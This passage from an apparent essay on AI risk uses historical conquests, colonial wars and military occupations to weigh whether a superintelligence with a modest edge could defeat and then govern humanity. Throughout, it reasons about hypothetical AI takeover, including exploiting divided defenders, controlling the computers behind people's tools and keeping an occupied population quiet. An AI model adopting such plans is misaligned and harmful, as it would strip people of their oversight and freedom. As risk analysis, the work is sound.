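Albuquerque matters most to the argument because he succeeded without epidemics and against opponents who had gunpowder. But he took ports rather than whole civilizations. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. In Asia and Africa they mostly deferred to strong local states, and they dominated the sea by default because those states cared mainly about land. Sharman's earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, also stresses the Europeans'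 ability to find local allies.

De Jesus largely agrees with Sharman, though he finds more use of European battlefield tactics in Asia. The Portuguese had better ships and naval guns, but little advantage on land after the first decades. In 1547 the governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men near Broach, in western India, to face the sultan of Gujarat, who had around 5,000 men, with cavalry, artillery and war elephants. The Gujaratis drew back to lure the Portuguese away from their boats. Castro saw the trap and returned to the landing place, where the sultan would not attack him.

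Kokotajlo replies that Albuquerque set out to take ports and succeeded, and that Malacca was itself a state, with far more people and soldiers than he had. That is fair, but it shows only that a small force can take control of something valuable, such as a trade route, when stronger powers have little interest in defending it. Those powers would presumably have fought much harder for their farmland and capitals.

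The Portuguese advantage also faded as others copied it. A Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese in 1522, and the Chinese reproduced captured Portuguese guns. In 1546 a Portuguese official counted more than 130 smuggled cannons in the kingdoms around Cochin. A superintelligence might keep its lead even if its opponents copied its weapons, because they would still have to out-think it as it designed new ones.

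### Later uses of the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison illustrates a huge advantage held by a state, whereas Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to illustrate a modest advantage held by a small group. The history fits Kokotajlo's version better, since the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and nearly destroyed his army.

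Other writers have put the conquistadors on longer lists of precedents for an AI takeover, next to the Norman conquest of England, the East India Company's rise in India and the Manchu conquest of China. These additions make it harder to dismiss the original three as flukes, but we still can't work out from a list of successes how often such attempts succeed. Some of the added conquests depended on divisions among the defenders as much as Cortés's did. The Manchus entered China in 1644 after rebels had taken Beijing, and a Chinese general opened a pass in the Great Wall for them.

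### What a small gap can do

The three conquests support only the claim that a small group with better weapons and more relevant experience can sometimes take control of a much larger society if that society is divided and does not understand what it is facing. Cortés needed Tlaxcala's grievance against the Aztecs. Pizarro needed Atahualpa to come to a meeting with only part of his army, which Atahualpa might not have done had he known what happened to the Aztec emperor.

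People who understood the danger did better. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, learned how they fought and led the rebellion of 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he could not retake Cuzco. The Dutch warned the Japanese government before an American fleet came in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, and Japan's ruler stayed away from the Americans. Japan kept its independence, although the Americans wanted trade more than conquest.

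The narrow-range argument would rule out these conquests as a warning about AI, just as it rules out Vietnam, unless they differ from Vietnam in some relevant way.

Conquests by small forces may tell us more about fighting a superintelligence than defeats of strong forces can. If a small advantage is enough to win in certain conditions, a larger advantage of the same kind should also be enough in those conditions, provided that being more capable doesn't make a side weaker. All three curves in the earlier table meet that requirement. A defeat doesn't show that a larger advantage would also fail, because a side that lost with a small advantage might have won with a bigger one. But the inference from conquests holds only where the conditions are similar, and it assumes that a superintelligence could turn better thinking into the advantages the conquistadors had, including weapons and people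 willing to fight for it.

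## Colonial wars in which the weaker side held out

The weapons and methods that won Mexico and Peru for Spain did not work in Chile. In *Power Over Peoples*, a history of technology and empire, Headrick asks why they failed there and in Africa. The reply that much weaker sides often resisted effectively in colonial wars relies on failures like these.

Collections of historical warnings about AI tend to leave out such cases. Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes the Scramble for Africa, in which European states divided up the continent in the late nineteenth century, but not Ethiopia, which beat its invader. A reader commented that the essay needed to analyze the many cases in which societies and living things fight off similar threats, as bodies fight off parasites. Miller agreed that including successful defenses would have made the essay stronger.

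The strength of the colonial-war reply depends on what "effectively" means. The weaker side might delay its conquest, win terms it wanted, or keep its independence. The four campaigns below are among the reply's best examples, and they did not all achieve the same things.

### The Mapuche in Chile

The Mapuche farmed and herded in what is now south-central Chile. Spanish settlers under Pedro de Valdivia reached their land around 1550 with horses, steel swords, armor and some firearms. The Mapuche fought on foot with clubs, bows and wooden spears.

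Lautaro, whom the Spanish had captured as a boy, did much to close this gap. He spent his teens as Valdivia's servant and then worked in his stables, where he could see that horses tire and die like any other animal. After he escaped, he had his fighters attack in relays so that the Spanish cavalry never got a rest. At Tucapel in December 1553, perhaps 10,000 Mapuche killed all 55 Spaniards, including Valdivia, and most of the native auxiliaries with them.

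Lautaro died in a Spanish attack in 1557, but the Mapuche kept his tactics and continued to borrow from the Spanish. In 1558 a Mapuche squad carried firearms into battle for the first time, though the Spanish won. The Mapuche also learned to fight on horseback. The Englewood Review of Books highlights this part of Headrick's account, in which peoples of the Americas adopted the horses that the Spanish had bred to conquer them.

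In December 1598 the Spanish governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, camped at Curalaba with 50 Spaniards and 300 auxiliaries and posted no sentries. A Mapuche war party of 150 or 600 men, depending on the account, killed nearly all of them in their tents. A general uprising followed, and within a few years the Mapuche had destroyed seven Spanish towns. Spain created a standing army for this frontier in 1604, but it never reconquered the heart of the region. From the mid-1600s it made treaties with the Mapuche instead, although raids and slave-taking continued and another large uprising began in 1655.

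The arrangement outlived the Spanish empire in Chile. After independence in 1818, the new republic stopped making treaties, and between 1861 and 1883 it conquered the Mapuche with modern rifles, railways and the telegraph. The Mapuche had held out for about 285 years after Curalaba.

Old World epidemics also killed large numbers of Mapuche, yet the Spanish did not conquer them. This counts against the view that disease decided the Spanish conquests in Mexico and Peru.

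### The Zulu in 1879

The Zulu kingdom in southern Africa had a king, a capital and an army of perhaps 35,000 to 60,000 men organized in regiments. Most of them carried spears and shields, and their guns were mostly old muskets. The British invaded in January 1879 with about 17,000 men, including African and colonial troops, and had breech-loading rifles and artillery.

The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, left part of his force in an unfortified camp at Isandlwana and took the rest out to look for the Zulu army. On January 22 that army attacked the camp with some 10,000 to 15,000 men. The Zulus surrounded about 1,800 defenders and killed more than 1,300 of them, losing between 1,000 and 3,000 of their own men.

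Later that day, 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus attacked the supply depot at Rorke's Drift, where about 150 men with the same type of rifle had put up barricades. The attackers killed 17 defenders and lost at least 351 men. That is about 20 men lost for each defender killed, compared with roughly one or two at Isandlwana. The British had the same technological advantage in both battles, and most of the difference came from how they used it. Biddle's argument about force employment applies here, although the attackers at Rorke's Drift had also marched a long way before fighting.

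The Zulu victory ended the first invasion but brought on a much stronger one. The British returned with about 24,000 men and more artillery, and this time they fought in tight formations or behind defenses. On July 4 they formed a hollow square outside the capital, Ulundi, broke the Zulu army in under an hour and burned the town. They later captured King Cetshwayo, sent him into exile and divided his kingdom among chiefs they chose. The war had lasted less than six months and killed nearly 7,000 Zulus.

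Cetshwayo had wanted a settlement, and had privately told his general to talk to the British before fighting them and ask why they had invaded. Even his complete victory at Isandlwana didn't get him one, because the British government was unwilling to be seen to lose and had plenty more troops to send.

### Māori fortifications

Britain fought several wars against Māori groups in New Zealand between 1845 and 1872. Belich (1986), in *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict*, argues that Māori won the first of them, fought the British to a stalemate in the second, and lost the third only when Britain mobilized 18,000 troops. Belich credits the invention of the "modern pā". A pā was traditionally a fortified settlement, but the modern kind was a system of trenches and underground shelters. Belich argues that Europeans built nothing so sophisticated until 1915.

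Māori commanders learned at Puketutu in 1845 that the British were formidable in open battle, and this shaped their later tactics, according to NZHistory, a government history website. They began building pā, or forts, specifically for the British to attack. Te Ara's *Origins of the wars* explains that one such fort served its purpose by making the British haul supplies and heavy guns uphill to a place of no strategic value. The defenders sheltered underground during the bombardment, shot at the infantry who came next, and could then abandon the fort with little loss.

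The British attacked three notable pā in this first war and took only one, Ruapekapeka, after a ten-day siege. The New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Fortifications of the New Zealand Wars*, which catalogs 505 forts built by both sides, adds that the campaign gave Māori across the country confidence that they could match Europeans in war.

The design succeeded most clearly at Gate Pā in April 1864. About 250 defenders faced 1,700 troops with 17 pieces of artillery, which fired for most of the day in what Scoop's *150 years since the Battle of Gate Pā* calls the heaviest bombardment of the New Zealand Wars. The pā had many small bunkers instead of a few large ones, so that a shell breaking into one would kill few people. Its designer, Pene Taka Tuaia, was said to have learned military engineering in the war of 1845–46, according to Royal Marines History, which also reports that shellfire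 killed at most 15 defenders. The British thought the position was wrecked and stormed it. They suffered 100 casualties within ten minutes and then fled, according to DigitalNZ's *War in Tauranga 1864*.

Less than eight weeks later, the British caught many of the same opponents at an unfinished position a few kilometers away and beat them badly. The British had already won the larger campaign in the Waikato region. Their force peaked at more than 11,000 in early 1864, while Māori fighters were part-time soldiers who had to go home to grow food. According to the Department of Conservation, Māori could keep up their largest defensive lines for only one spring and summer. A law of 1863 also let the government confiscate the land of groups it considered rebels, and it took about 16,000 square kilometers. The British could therefore win by taking and holding land, even if they lost a battle at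 a particular fort. The Māori King's followers withdrew behind a frontier that the government garrisoned for about 20 years.

Belich's account has critics. Sinclair (1989), in an admiring review, still agreed with an earlier historian that Māori had "no ultimate answer" to British rifles, modern guns and siege trenches, and added that Māori leaders did not coordinate their campaigns. Hill (2013), in *The First Taranaki War*, argues that Belich is wrong on some key points about the second war, but finds the older military histories incomplete too. Hilliard, in *Wrighting it*, thought that critics of a more provocative claim, that Māori had invented trench warfare, seemed to have a point. The colonial-war reply depends only on the more modest claim that a few hundred people with shovels could neutralize artillery they couldn't match, which the casualties at Gate Pā support.

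### Ethiopia at Adwa

Italy and Ethiopia signed a treaty in 1889 that had two versions. The Italian version made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, and the emperor, Menelik II, rejected it. Italy invaded to enforce its version. On March 1, 1896, near the town of Adwa, Menelik's army of 73,000 to 100,000 fought an Italian colonial force of 15,000 to 18,000.

The gap in weapons was much smaller than at Isandlwana. Menelik had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including the Italians, and most of his soldiers had guns. Italy was still far richer and could make its own weapons, but few of its resources had reached the mountains of northern Ethiopia. The Italian general, Oreste Baratieri, knew that Menelik's army was running out of food and might soon have to disperse, but his government was pressing him to act. His brigades advanced at night over rough country with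 a poor map, lost touch with each other, and had to fight separately. About 6,000 of his men died, and the Ethiopians captured nearly 4,000.

In the treaty of October 1896, Italy gave up its claim and recognized Ethiopia as an independent country. Britain and France soon made treaties with Menelik as an equal. Italy still kept its neighboring colony of Eritrea.

Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935. At Amba Aradam the following February, 70,000 Italians with 170 aircraft fought 80,000 Ethiopians. The Italians had about 15 times as many field guns and 12 times as many machine guns. They suffered about 800 casualties and killed 6,000 Ethiopians. Italy occupied the country until 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove it out.

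### Grading the four

| People | Delayed conquest | Won terms | Kept independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapuche | By about three centuries | Yes, in treaties with Spain | Until 1883 |
| Zulu | By about five months | No | No |
| Māori | By months in Waikato, by decades in some other areas | In the north, in 1846 | No |
| Ethiopians | By 40 years | Yes, in 1896 | Until 1936, and again from 1941 |

The Zulu case is the most famous of these wars but the weakest example of holding out. Zulu soldiers armed mainly with spears beat British troops with rifles in one battle, at Isandlwana, but the resistance achieved very little by any of the three standards.

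How we grade the Māori resistance depends on which war we look at. The leaders of the northern war, Hōne Heke and Kawiti, kept their land, and the flagstaff that Heke had cut down as a symbol of British authority stayed down for the rest of his life. Sinclair reports Belich's view that Heke never tried to expel the settlers and wanted only to regulate contact with them and preserve local independence. If so, he got some of what he fought for. But NZHistory notes that the governor, George Grey, largely ignored the wish for partnership in government that had led to the war. It adds that some historians credit Grey's leniency with keeping Heke's people neutral in the wars of the 1860s. A stronger side can sometimes gain by giving one opponent good terms while it prepares to fight another.

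The colonial-war reply is correct about the Mapuche and the Ethiopians, who met all three standards for long periods. People living under Mapuche rule in 1700 would not have called the resistance a failure.

### What helped the weaker side

All four peoples used their enemy's weapons to some extent, but how much this helped depended heavily on the weapon and the support it needed. Mapuche herders could breed horses without help from Spain. Menelik could not make rifles in large numbers, so he depended on European countries that were willing to sell to him partly because they were Italy's rivals. The Zulu captured hundreds of modern rifles at Isandlwana but had little time to train with them and no reliable supply of cartridges.

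The forests of southern Chile and the mountains around Adwa helped the weaker side. Māori engineers built earthworks to protect themselves from the guns.

Disease did more than any army to keep Europeans out of Africa, though it protected none of these four peoples. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power Over Peoples*, Headrick argues that malaria and other diseases kept Europeans out of most of the continent for four centuries and prevented the Portuguese from repeating in Africa what the Spanish had done in America. This protection ended when nineteenth-century doctors learned to prevent malaria with quinine. An AI would be immune to malaria, but it would have physical needs such as electricity and replacement parts.

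Scattered authority made the Mapuche hard to defeat. Pizarro had gained control of the Inca state by capturing its ruler, but the Mapuche had no single ruler to capture. An assembly of chiefs chose a leader for each war and could replace him if he died or did badly. After the Spanish killed Lautaro, one of these war leaders, the war went on for another century. The Zulu, who had a king and a capital, lost both within months of the British invasion. But scattered authority also made a people easier to divide. Some Māori tribes fought for the British, and two Māori leaders who fought campaigns at the same time in 1868 did not coordinate them. One of them, Titokowaru, had conquered southern Taranaki when his army deserted him, apparently because he had an affair with another chief's wife.

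The invader's commitment may have mattered most. Mack's argument about stakes fits Italy, where defeat at Adwa brought down the government and the next one made peace, but not Britain in 1879, where defeat led the government to send more troops. The weaker side can't easily tell before a battle how the invader will react to losing it. An AI that had decided it needed to disarm humanity would presumably react more like Britain, since it would have nowhere to withdraw to.

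### Understanding what beat you

The two sides in these wars differed in equipment and institutions. Lautaro could work out the weaknesses of cavalry because he was as intelligent as the men who rode it, and the Māori who designed the bunkers understood artillery about as well as the gunners did. If the gap had been in intelligence, they might not have managed this. So the colonial-war reply doesn't defeat the narrow-range argument, because the reply's best examples depend on the two sides having similar minds.

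Many of the British believed they were fighting across a cognitive gap. According to Sinclair, they thought Māori lacked the higher mental faculties, and an army doctor wrote that Māori could produce "not one good example of invention". Belich shows that the British consistently exaggerated how many Māori they had fought and killed, because they could not believe that non-Europeans had beaten them. The modern pā is good evidence that the British were wrong about the gap.

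British engineers took the forts more seriously. Engineering New Zealand reports that they surveyed Ruapekapeka twice after the battle and built a scale model of it for teaching. In the second war, in Taranaki, the British dug long trenches toward pā instead of charging across open ground, and Hill cites an officer who thought this had probably ended the war. Foy (2023), in *Ungentlemanly Warfare*, similarly describes an exchange of strategic ideas between the two sides. So the stronger side can also learn from the weaker side's inventions, and a superintelligence would presumably do so faster than the British engineers did.

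Copying doesn't always require understanding. Europeans were taking quinine against malaria long before anyone discovered the parasite that causes the disease, in 1880. Humans might similarly be able to use a medicine or weapon designed by a superintelligence, even if no human could explain how it worked. But inventing a defense against something new takes more understanding than using a captured example of it. If a superintelligence attacked in ways that humans could not make sense of, they might be unable to invent a defense equivalent to the bunker.

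Even between people with equally good minds, copying technology often fails. Buying rifles is much easier than developing a country's capacity to make them. Headrick writes that some societies tried to adopt Western technology wholesale, and that Japan succeeded but failures such as Egypt's in the early nineteenth century were more common.

### Humans with AI tools

Even if humans can't copy a better mind, they might be able to use one. Grace argues that "human-level capability" rises as people get better tools. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human of 2022 using an image generator. The relevant opponent for an advanced AI is therefore a human with the best AI tools of the day. If people always have tools with the same abilities as the agents, an agent may never get an overwhelming lead at the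 tasks that matter.

People could buy what AI systems produce, much as Menelik bought rifles. Grace's picture of how moderately superhuman AI would enter the economy makes this more plausible, because companies would mostly sell their systems' output to anyone who wanted it instead of hoarding it. She also thinks people would have a reason to prefer tools slightly worse than agents, since they could not be sure of an agent's goals.

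She doesn't claim that humans with tools would beat AI agents. Her point is that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent by other means. She also lists three advantages that an agent might keep:

- There may be no equivalent tool, for example if training a system to be capable enough always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal at every step of a task, while a tool that does one part of the task does not.
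- People use the abilities of their own minds more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic will use it all day, but a person with a calculator takes it out only for sums that seem worth the trouble.

Grace thinks the last of these matters mostly for quick, unimportant tasks, because people will readily use a calculator before a big financial decision. A general staff planning next year's campaign could spend a week with its tools, so an agent might gain little from smoother access to the same abilities. But in air defense or a cyberattack, the few seconds a human needs to read a screen could decide the outcome. Grace expects agents to have a substantial advantage in fast-changing strategic situations.

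The first exception looks more serious than it did when she wrote in 2022. AI companies have since put much of their effort into agents, and people increasingly give these systems whole tasks. If the best available "tool" is an agent, humans who rely on it are closer to Cortés's allies than to Menelik, because they have a powerful partner whose aims may differ from theirs, and they may find that out only after the war. This problem would be worst if the attacking AI and the humans' tools were versions of the same model.

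Tools could also come too late. Suppose that the stronger side's capability doubles every *T* years, and the weaker side gets everything the stronger side has, but *L* years later. The stronger side then always leads by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

If capability doubles every 40 years and the weaker side takes 20 years to copy new tools, the stronger side is ahead by a factor of about 1.4, and a defender with mountains and greater numbers might well cope. If capability doubles every three months and copying takes a year, the factor is 16, even though the delay is 20 times shorter. Cutting the delay to one month would lower the factor to about 1.3. These numbers are invented, but they show that when progress is very fast, humans could keep up only with nearly current tools.

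Grace's reply works best if the AI is only moderately ahead, people have wide access to tools they can trust, and the decisive contests are slow. It fails if the leading AI keeps its best abilities to itself, or if it controls the computers that people's tools run on, a problem that countries buying rifles didn't have because they could take the rifles home.

### Losing in the end

Most peoples who resisted European conquest eventually lost. Headrick cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914, so about three quarters of the land outside their control in 1800 had come under it by 1914. Land area is a rough measure, since it includes deserts and doesn't show who fought, but the figures suggest that Ethiopia was an exception. Choosing four famous resisters from this period is as selective as choosing three famous conquistadors.

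The resisters mostly lost after the technological gap had widened. The Mapuche held out against Spanish swords and muskets but not against Chilean rifles and railways. The Ethiopians won in 1896, when both armies had rifles, and lost in 1936, when only Italy had an air force. In both cases, the gap in equipment had grown while the minds on the two sides remained as similar as before. We would expect these defeats if the size of the gap matters, even though a weaker side can survive a moderate one. But the later invaders also cared more about winning. Chile wanted the neighboring land for its own farmers, and Italy sent several times as many men in 1935 as in 1895, so the wider gap may not fully explain the defeats.

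The attackers in these cases benefited from time because their technology was improving faster than the defenders could copy it. People facing an AI could probably delay their defeat if they had dispersed authority, good terrain and some of the AI's technology. Whether the delay would help them depends on what they could do with the extra time. Ethiopia lost its independence for only five years because Italy went to war with Britain in 1940 and the British had an army nearby. Humanity could expect that kind of rescue only from another AI.

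## Winning battles and governing people afterwards

Italy took Ethiopia's capital in 1936 after seven months of war, but Ethiopian fighters held out in the countryside throughout the five-year occupation. Much stronger armies have since had similar trouble. A large advantage has usually brought decisive conventional victory when the enemy's army fought in the open, but it has brought lasting control much less reliably.

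### Iraq and Afghanistan

The Gulf War of 1991, Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead, shows how complete a victory in battle can be. His essay series Situational Awareness puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. The coalition barely matched the Iraqis in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had plenty of time to dig in. It still won the ground war in 100 hours, though this followed more than five weeks of bombing. The coalition lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. About half of the coalition's deaths came from accidents or other causes outside combat, so the fighting was even more one-sided than these totals.

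The coalition wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and did not try to govern Iraq, so we can't learn about durable control from this war. Shia Iraqis in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled within days of the ceasefire. Saddam Hussein's remaining forces crushed the southern revolt, and he ruled for another 12 years.

The United States tried to govern Iraq after invading it in 2003. Its forces took Baghdad in three weeks, and about 140 Americans had died by May 1, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. An insurgency and then a civil war followed. By the time the last American troops left in December 2011, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 Americans had died, with about 97 percent of the American deaths coming after Bush's announcement.

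The Americans sharply reduced the violence in 2007 and 2008 by sending more troops and paying Sunni fighters who had turned against al-Qaeda, but the improvement didn't last. In June 2014 the Islamic State, which had grown out of the insurgency, captured the city of Mosul from Iraqi troops who far outnumbered its fighters, and American forces went back. Still, Saddam's regime never returned, and the political system set up during the occupation was still in place more than a decade after the occupation ended, so the American failure to control Iraq was costly but only partial.

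Afghanistan is a clearer case. American bombing began in October 2001, and the Taliban government had lost its last major city by December. Only a few hundred Americans fought on the ground, alongside thousands of Afghan allies, much as Cortés had fought alongside the Tlaxcalans. The United States and its partners then spent 20 years building a new state. The American force alone reached about 100,000 troops at its peak, and more than 2,400 American troops died in the war. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the Taliban entered Kabul nine days after taking their first provincial capital.

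### How often occupations succeed

*Occupational Hazards* (2004), by the political scientist David Edelstein, is the most systematic study of what happens after such victories. He defines an occupation as temporary control of territory by a state that claims no permanent right to it, and he found 24 between 1815 and 2003 whose results he could judge. He counts an occupation as a success if it protected the occupier's interests long after it ended, and did so at a reasonable cost. Seven succeeded, 4 had mixed results and 13 failed.

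Six of the seven successes began during or just after the Second World War, and the seventh was the occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. Edelstein argues that three conditions make people tolerate an occupier long enough for the occupation to succeed: they need help rebuilding, they and the occupier fear the same outside enemy, and they believe the occupier will leave.

| Condition | Succeeded | Mixed | Failed |
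|---|---|---|---|
| Population needed help: yes | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Threat: shared outside enemy | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Internal | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Promise to leave: credible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The shared enemy seems to matter most. John McCloy, who governed the American zone of West Germany from 1949, recalled that the Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where people were most afraid of the Soviet Union, but heard more criticism elsewhere in the country. Japan's prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, was eager for the Americans to leave but grateful to them for keeping Soviet troops out. But all seven cases with a shared outside enemy come from the same few years, so we can't tell how much of the outcome was due to fear of the Soviet Union and how much to whatever else was unusual about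 1945, such as the completeness of the German and Japanese defeats.

Edelstein wrote in 2004 that the occupation of Iraq seemed headed for failure, which was largely right. He also expected occupations facing both internal and external threats to be more likely to fail, and put Bosnia and Kosovo in that group. Neither went back to war in the following 20 years, though foreign troops stayed in both.

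The main problem with applying these figures to AI is Edelstein's definition of failure. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and did not fully leave until 1954. Edelstein counts this as a failure because it cost far more than British leaders had expected and fed Egyptian nationalism. The historian Niall Ferguson counts it as a success because Britain kept the Suez Canal safe for its shipping. Edelstein also counts the American occupation of Haiti as a failure, though it lasted 19 years with about 2,000 troops. Either result might be enough for an AI that needed a population to stay quiet for two decades.

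The list also leaves out colonies, annexations, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which lasted more than 40 years. These are some of the best examples of durable control. So the 54 percent failure rate measures how often temporary occupations were not worthwhile, rather than how often conquerors lose control.

A victor can also try to avoid an occupation by installing a friendly government and leaving. Alexander Downes, another political scientist, studied two centuries of such cases in *Catastrophic Success* (2021). He found that overthrowing a foreign government makes civil war there more likely, makes the new leader more likely to lose power violently, and does not reduce later conflict between the two states. One reason is that the defeated army may break up, leaving thousands of armed men without jobs. The American authorities in Iraq caused this by disbanding the Iraqi army in May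 2003. Foreign powers often overthrow governments in countries that are already unstable, so some of the civil wars might have happened anyway. But installing a new government has clearly not been an easy way to get lasting control.

### How many troops it takes

The number of soldiers needed to beat an army depends mostly on that army. James Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argues that the number needed to keep order depends on the size of the population, because troops have to protect and watch people wherever they live. He counted soldiers and police together and compared them with the number of inhabitants:

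| Place | Security forces per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the first months of occupation | 2.2 |
| United States, ordinary policing | 2.3 |
| Punjab, India, fighting Sikh militants | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 20 |

The Indian government's brutality in Punjab did not let it manage with a small force. Its campaign included hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and still required about 115,000 men.

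Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and wrote that large forces were necessary for success but did not guarantee it. The highest figures nevertheless became a rule of thumb that stabilizing a country takes 20 troops per 1,000 people. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan applied this ratio to Iraq in 2003 and concluded that a country of 25 million would require 500,000 foreign troops. When the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the occupation would need several hundred thousand troops, the deputy secretary of defense called his estimate "wildly off the mark". The actual force was about 150,000, or 6 per 1,000 people.

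The small number of troops does not alone explain why the occupation failed. The United States began its occupation of Japan with 450,000 troops for about 72 million people, which is also about 6 per 1,000, and it met hardly any violent resistance.

Larger samples also suggest that numbers matter only moderately. Jeffrey Friedman collected data on 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War for *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011). He found that more troops per inhabitant went with more success, but the relationship was not strong, and nothing special happened at 20 per 1,000. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a British defense study of 34 conflicts that compared troops with insurgents instead of inhabitants. Governments with a 10-to-1 advantage had a 47 percent chance of success, and those with a 100-to-1 advantage had a 77 percent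 chance. If *R* is the ratio of troops to insurgents, these two figures fit the line

$$P = 0.17 + 0.30\,\log_{10} R$$

An advantage of 1,000 to 1 would then give a 107 percent chance, which is impossible, so the line must flatten somewhere above the observed range. As with gaps in intelligence, the data can't show where this happens.

Governments tend to send more troops, as they do helicopters, to wars that are going badly, so troop numbers could have a larger effect than these studies suggest. Even then, other factors would have to explain at least part of the difference between Japan and Iraq.

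### Governing through local people

One difference between the occupations of Japan and Iraq was who governed. The Americans in Japan did not know the language or the country well, so they relied on the existing Japanese bureaucracy and kept the emperor as a symbol, although they barred about 200,000 people from public office. Japanese officials kept collecting taxes and police kept patrolling. In Iraq, the occupation authorities dismissed much of the old government along with the army.

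*Networks of Domination* (Paul MacDonald, 2014) compares British expansion in India, South Africa and Nigeria, and argues that military and technological superiority does not explain where it succeeded. According to the book, the British did best where they already had ties to local elites who would work with them, and where those elites were too divided to resist together. The British also relied on local help to govern. In India around 1900, roughly a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service, most of them British, headed an administration that governed nearly 300 million people, but Indian clerks, policemen, soldiers and princes did almost all of the work.

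MacDonald studies only a few colonies of one empire, so we can't learn from his book how much collaborators matter on average. Edelstein found no clear advantage in ruling through local officials. Direct rule succeeded in the American zone of Germany, as indirect rule did in Japan, and indirect rule failed in Haiti because Haitians saw their leaders as puppets.

Collaborators give a conqueror local knowledge and labor, but they also have aims of their own. Downes argues that a leader installed from abroad has to please both the foreign patron and the people at home, who usually want different things, so satisfying one angers the other. Local politicians can also use the conqueror against their rivals, as they did in Cuba. The United States left in 1902 but kept a right to return if there was unrest, which gave the party that lost the 1905 election a reason to create some. American troops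 returned in 1906.

### Why control is harder than victory

An army has to gather to fight, which makes it easier to find, and it collapses once enough of its units break. A population is spread over a whole country and has no such breaking point. Armored divisions can pass through a village in ten minutes on the way to the capital, but whoever wants to control the village has to stay and protect its mayor from threats.

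The occupier's troops therefore have to stay, and they need to rest. Quinlivan worked out what this means for an army that rotates its units. If a fraction *f* of the army is deployed at any time and each tour lasts *T* months, a soldier who comes home has

$$T\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

months before the next tour. With six-month tours and a fifth of the army abroad, that is 24 months. With a third abroad, it is 12, and the soldiers have to spend part of that time retraining for ordinary war. Quinlivan calculated that keeping 10 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in a country of only one million could occupy about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions.

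Even a large force can't be everywhere, so an occupier needs local people to run the water supply, identify strangers and testify in court. The insurgents may punish these people once the occupier leaves, so the risk of cooperating depends on how long they expect it to stay. Enough of the remaining population also has to consent, at least by not helping the insurgents. Edelstein points out that even a small nationalist minority can inflict more losses than the occupier will accept.

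These requirements conflict because the occupier needs years to train officials and build trust, but people become less willing to put up with foreign soldiers as the years pass. Announcing a departure date reassures the population, but insurgents who believe it only have to wait. In February 2020 the United States promised the Taliban that it would withdraw from Afghanistan within 14 months, and many Afghan officials and soldiers began to think about which side would remain afterwards.

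Finally, control lasts only as long as the occupier is willing to commit resources to it. The Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, a summary of Edelstein's later book on 26 occupations, describes how discontent grows at home when an occupation goes badly. The occupier can then leave without achieving its aims or stay and commit more. Britain promised to leave Egypt nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 but kept deciding that it had to stay.

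An army needs to win a war only once, but it then has to keep control in every year of the occupation. Suppose an occupier has a 95 percent chance of keeping control in any given year, and that the years are independent. The chance of keeping control for 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Most such occupations would fail within 20 years, even though the occupier nearly always keeps control in any one year. If the annual chance rose to 99.5 percent, the chance of lasting 20 years would be about 90 percent. So if greater intelligence prevented most of the ordinary mistakes of occupation, it could make long-term control much more likely.

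### The Iran war of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the latest test of what faster military analysis can achieve. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other top officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

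Many people expected the government to fall. On the day of the attack, 55 percent of bets on the prediction site Polymarket were on the regime collapsing by the end of 2027, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (2026), but by early June that share had dropped to 13 percent. Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026) reported that the opposition was still divided and repression had intensified.

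In June the two countries signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Hussain (2026), in *No victory, no defeat*, wrote that the war had by then killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that many analysts expected the agreement to collapse. Al-Shalchi and Myre (2026), in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*, found in late August that Iran's government had taken an even harder line.

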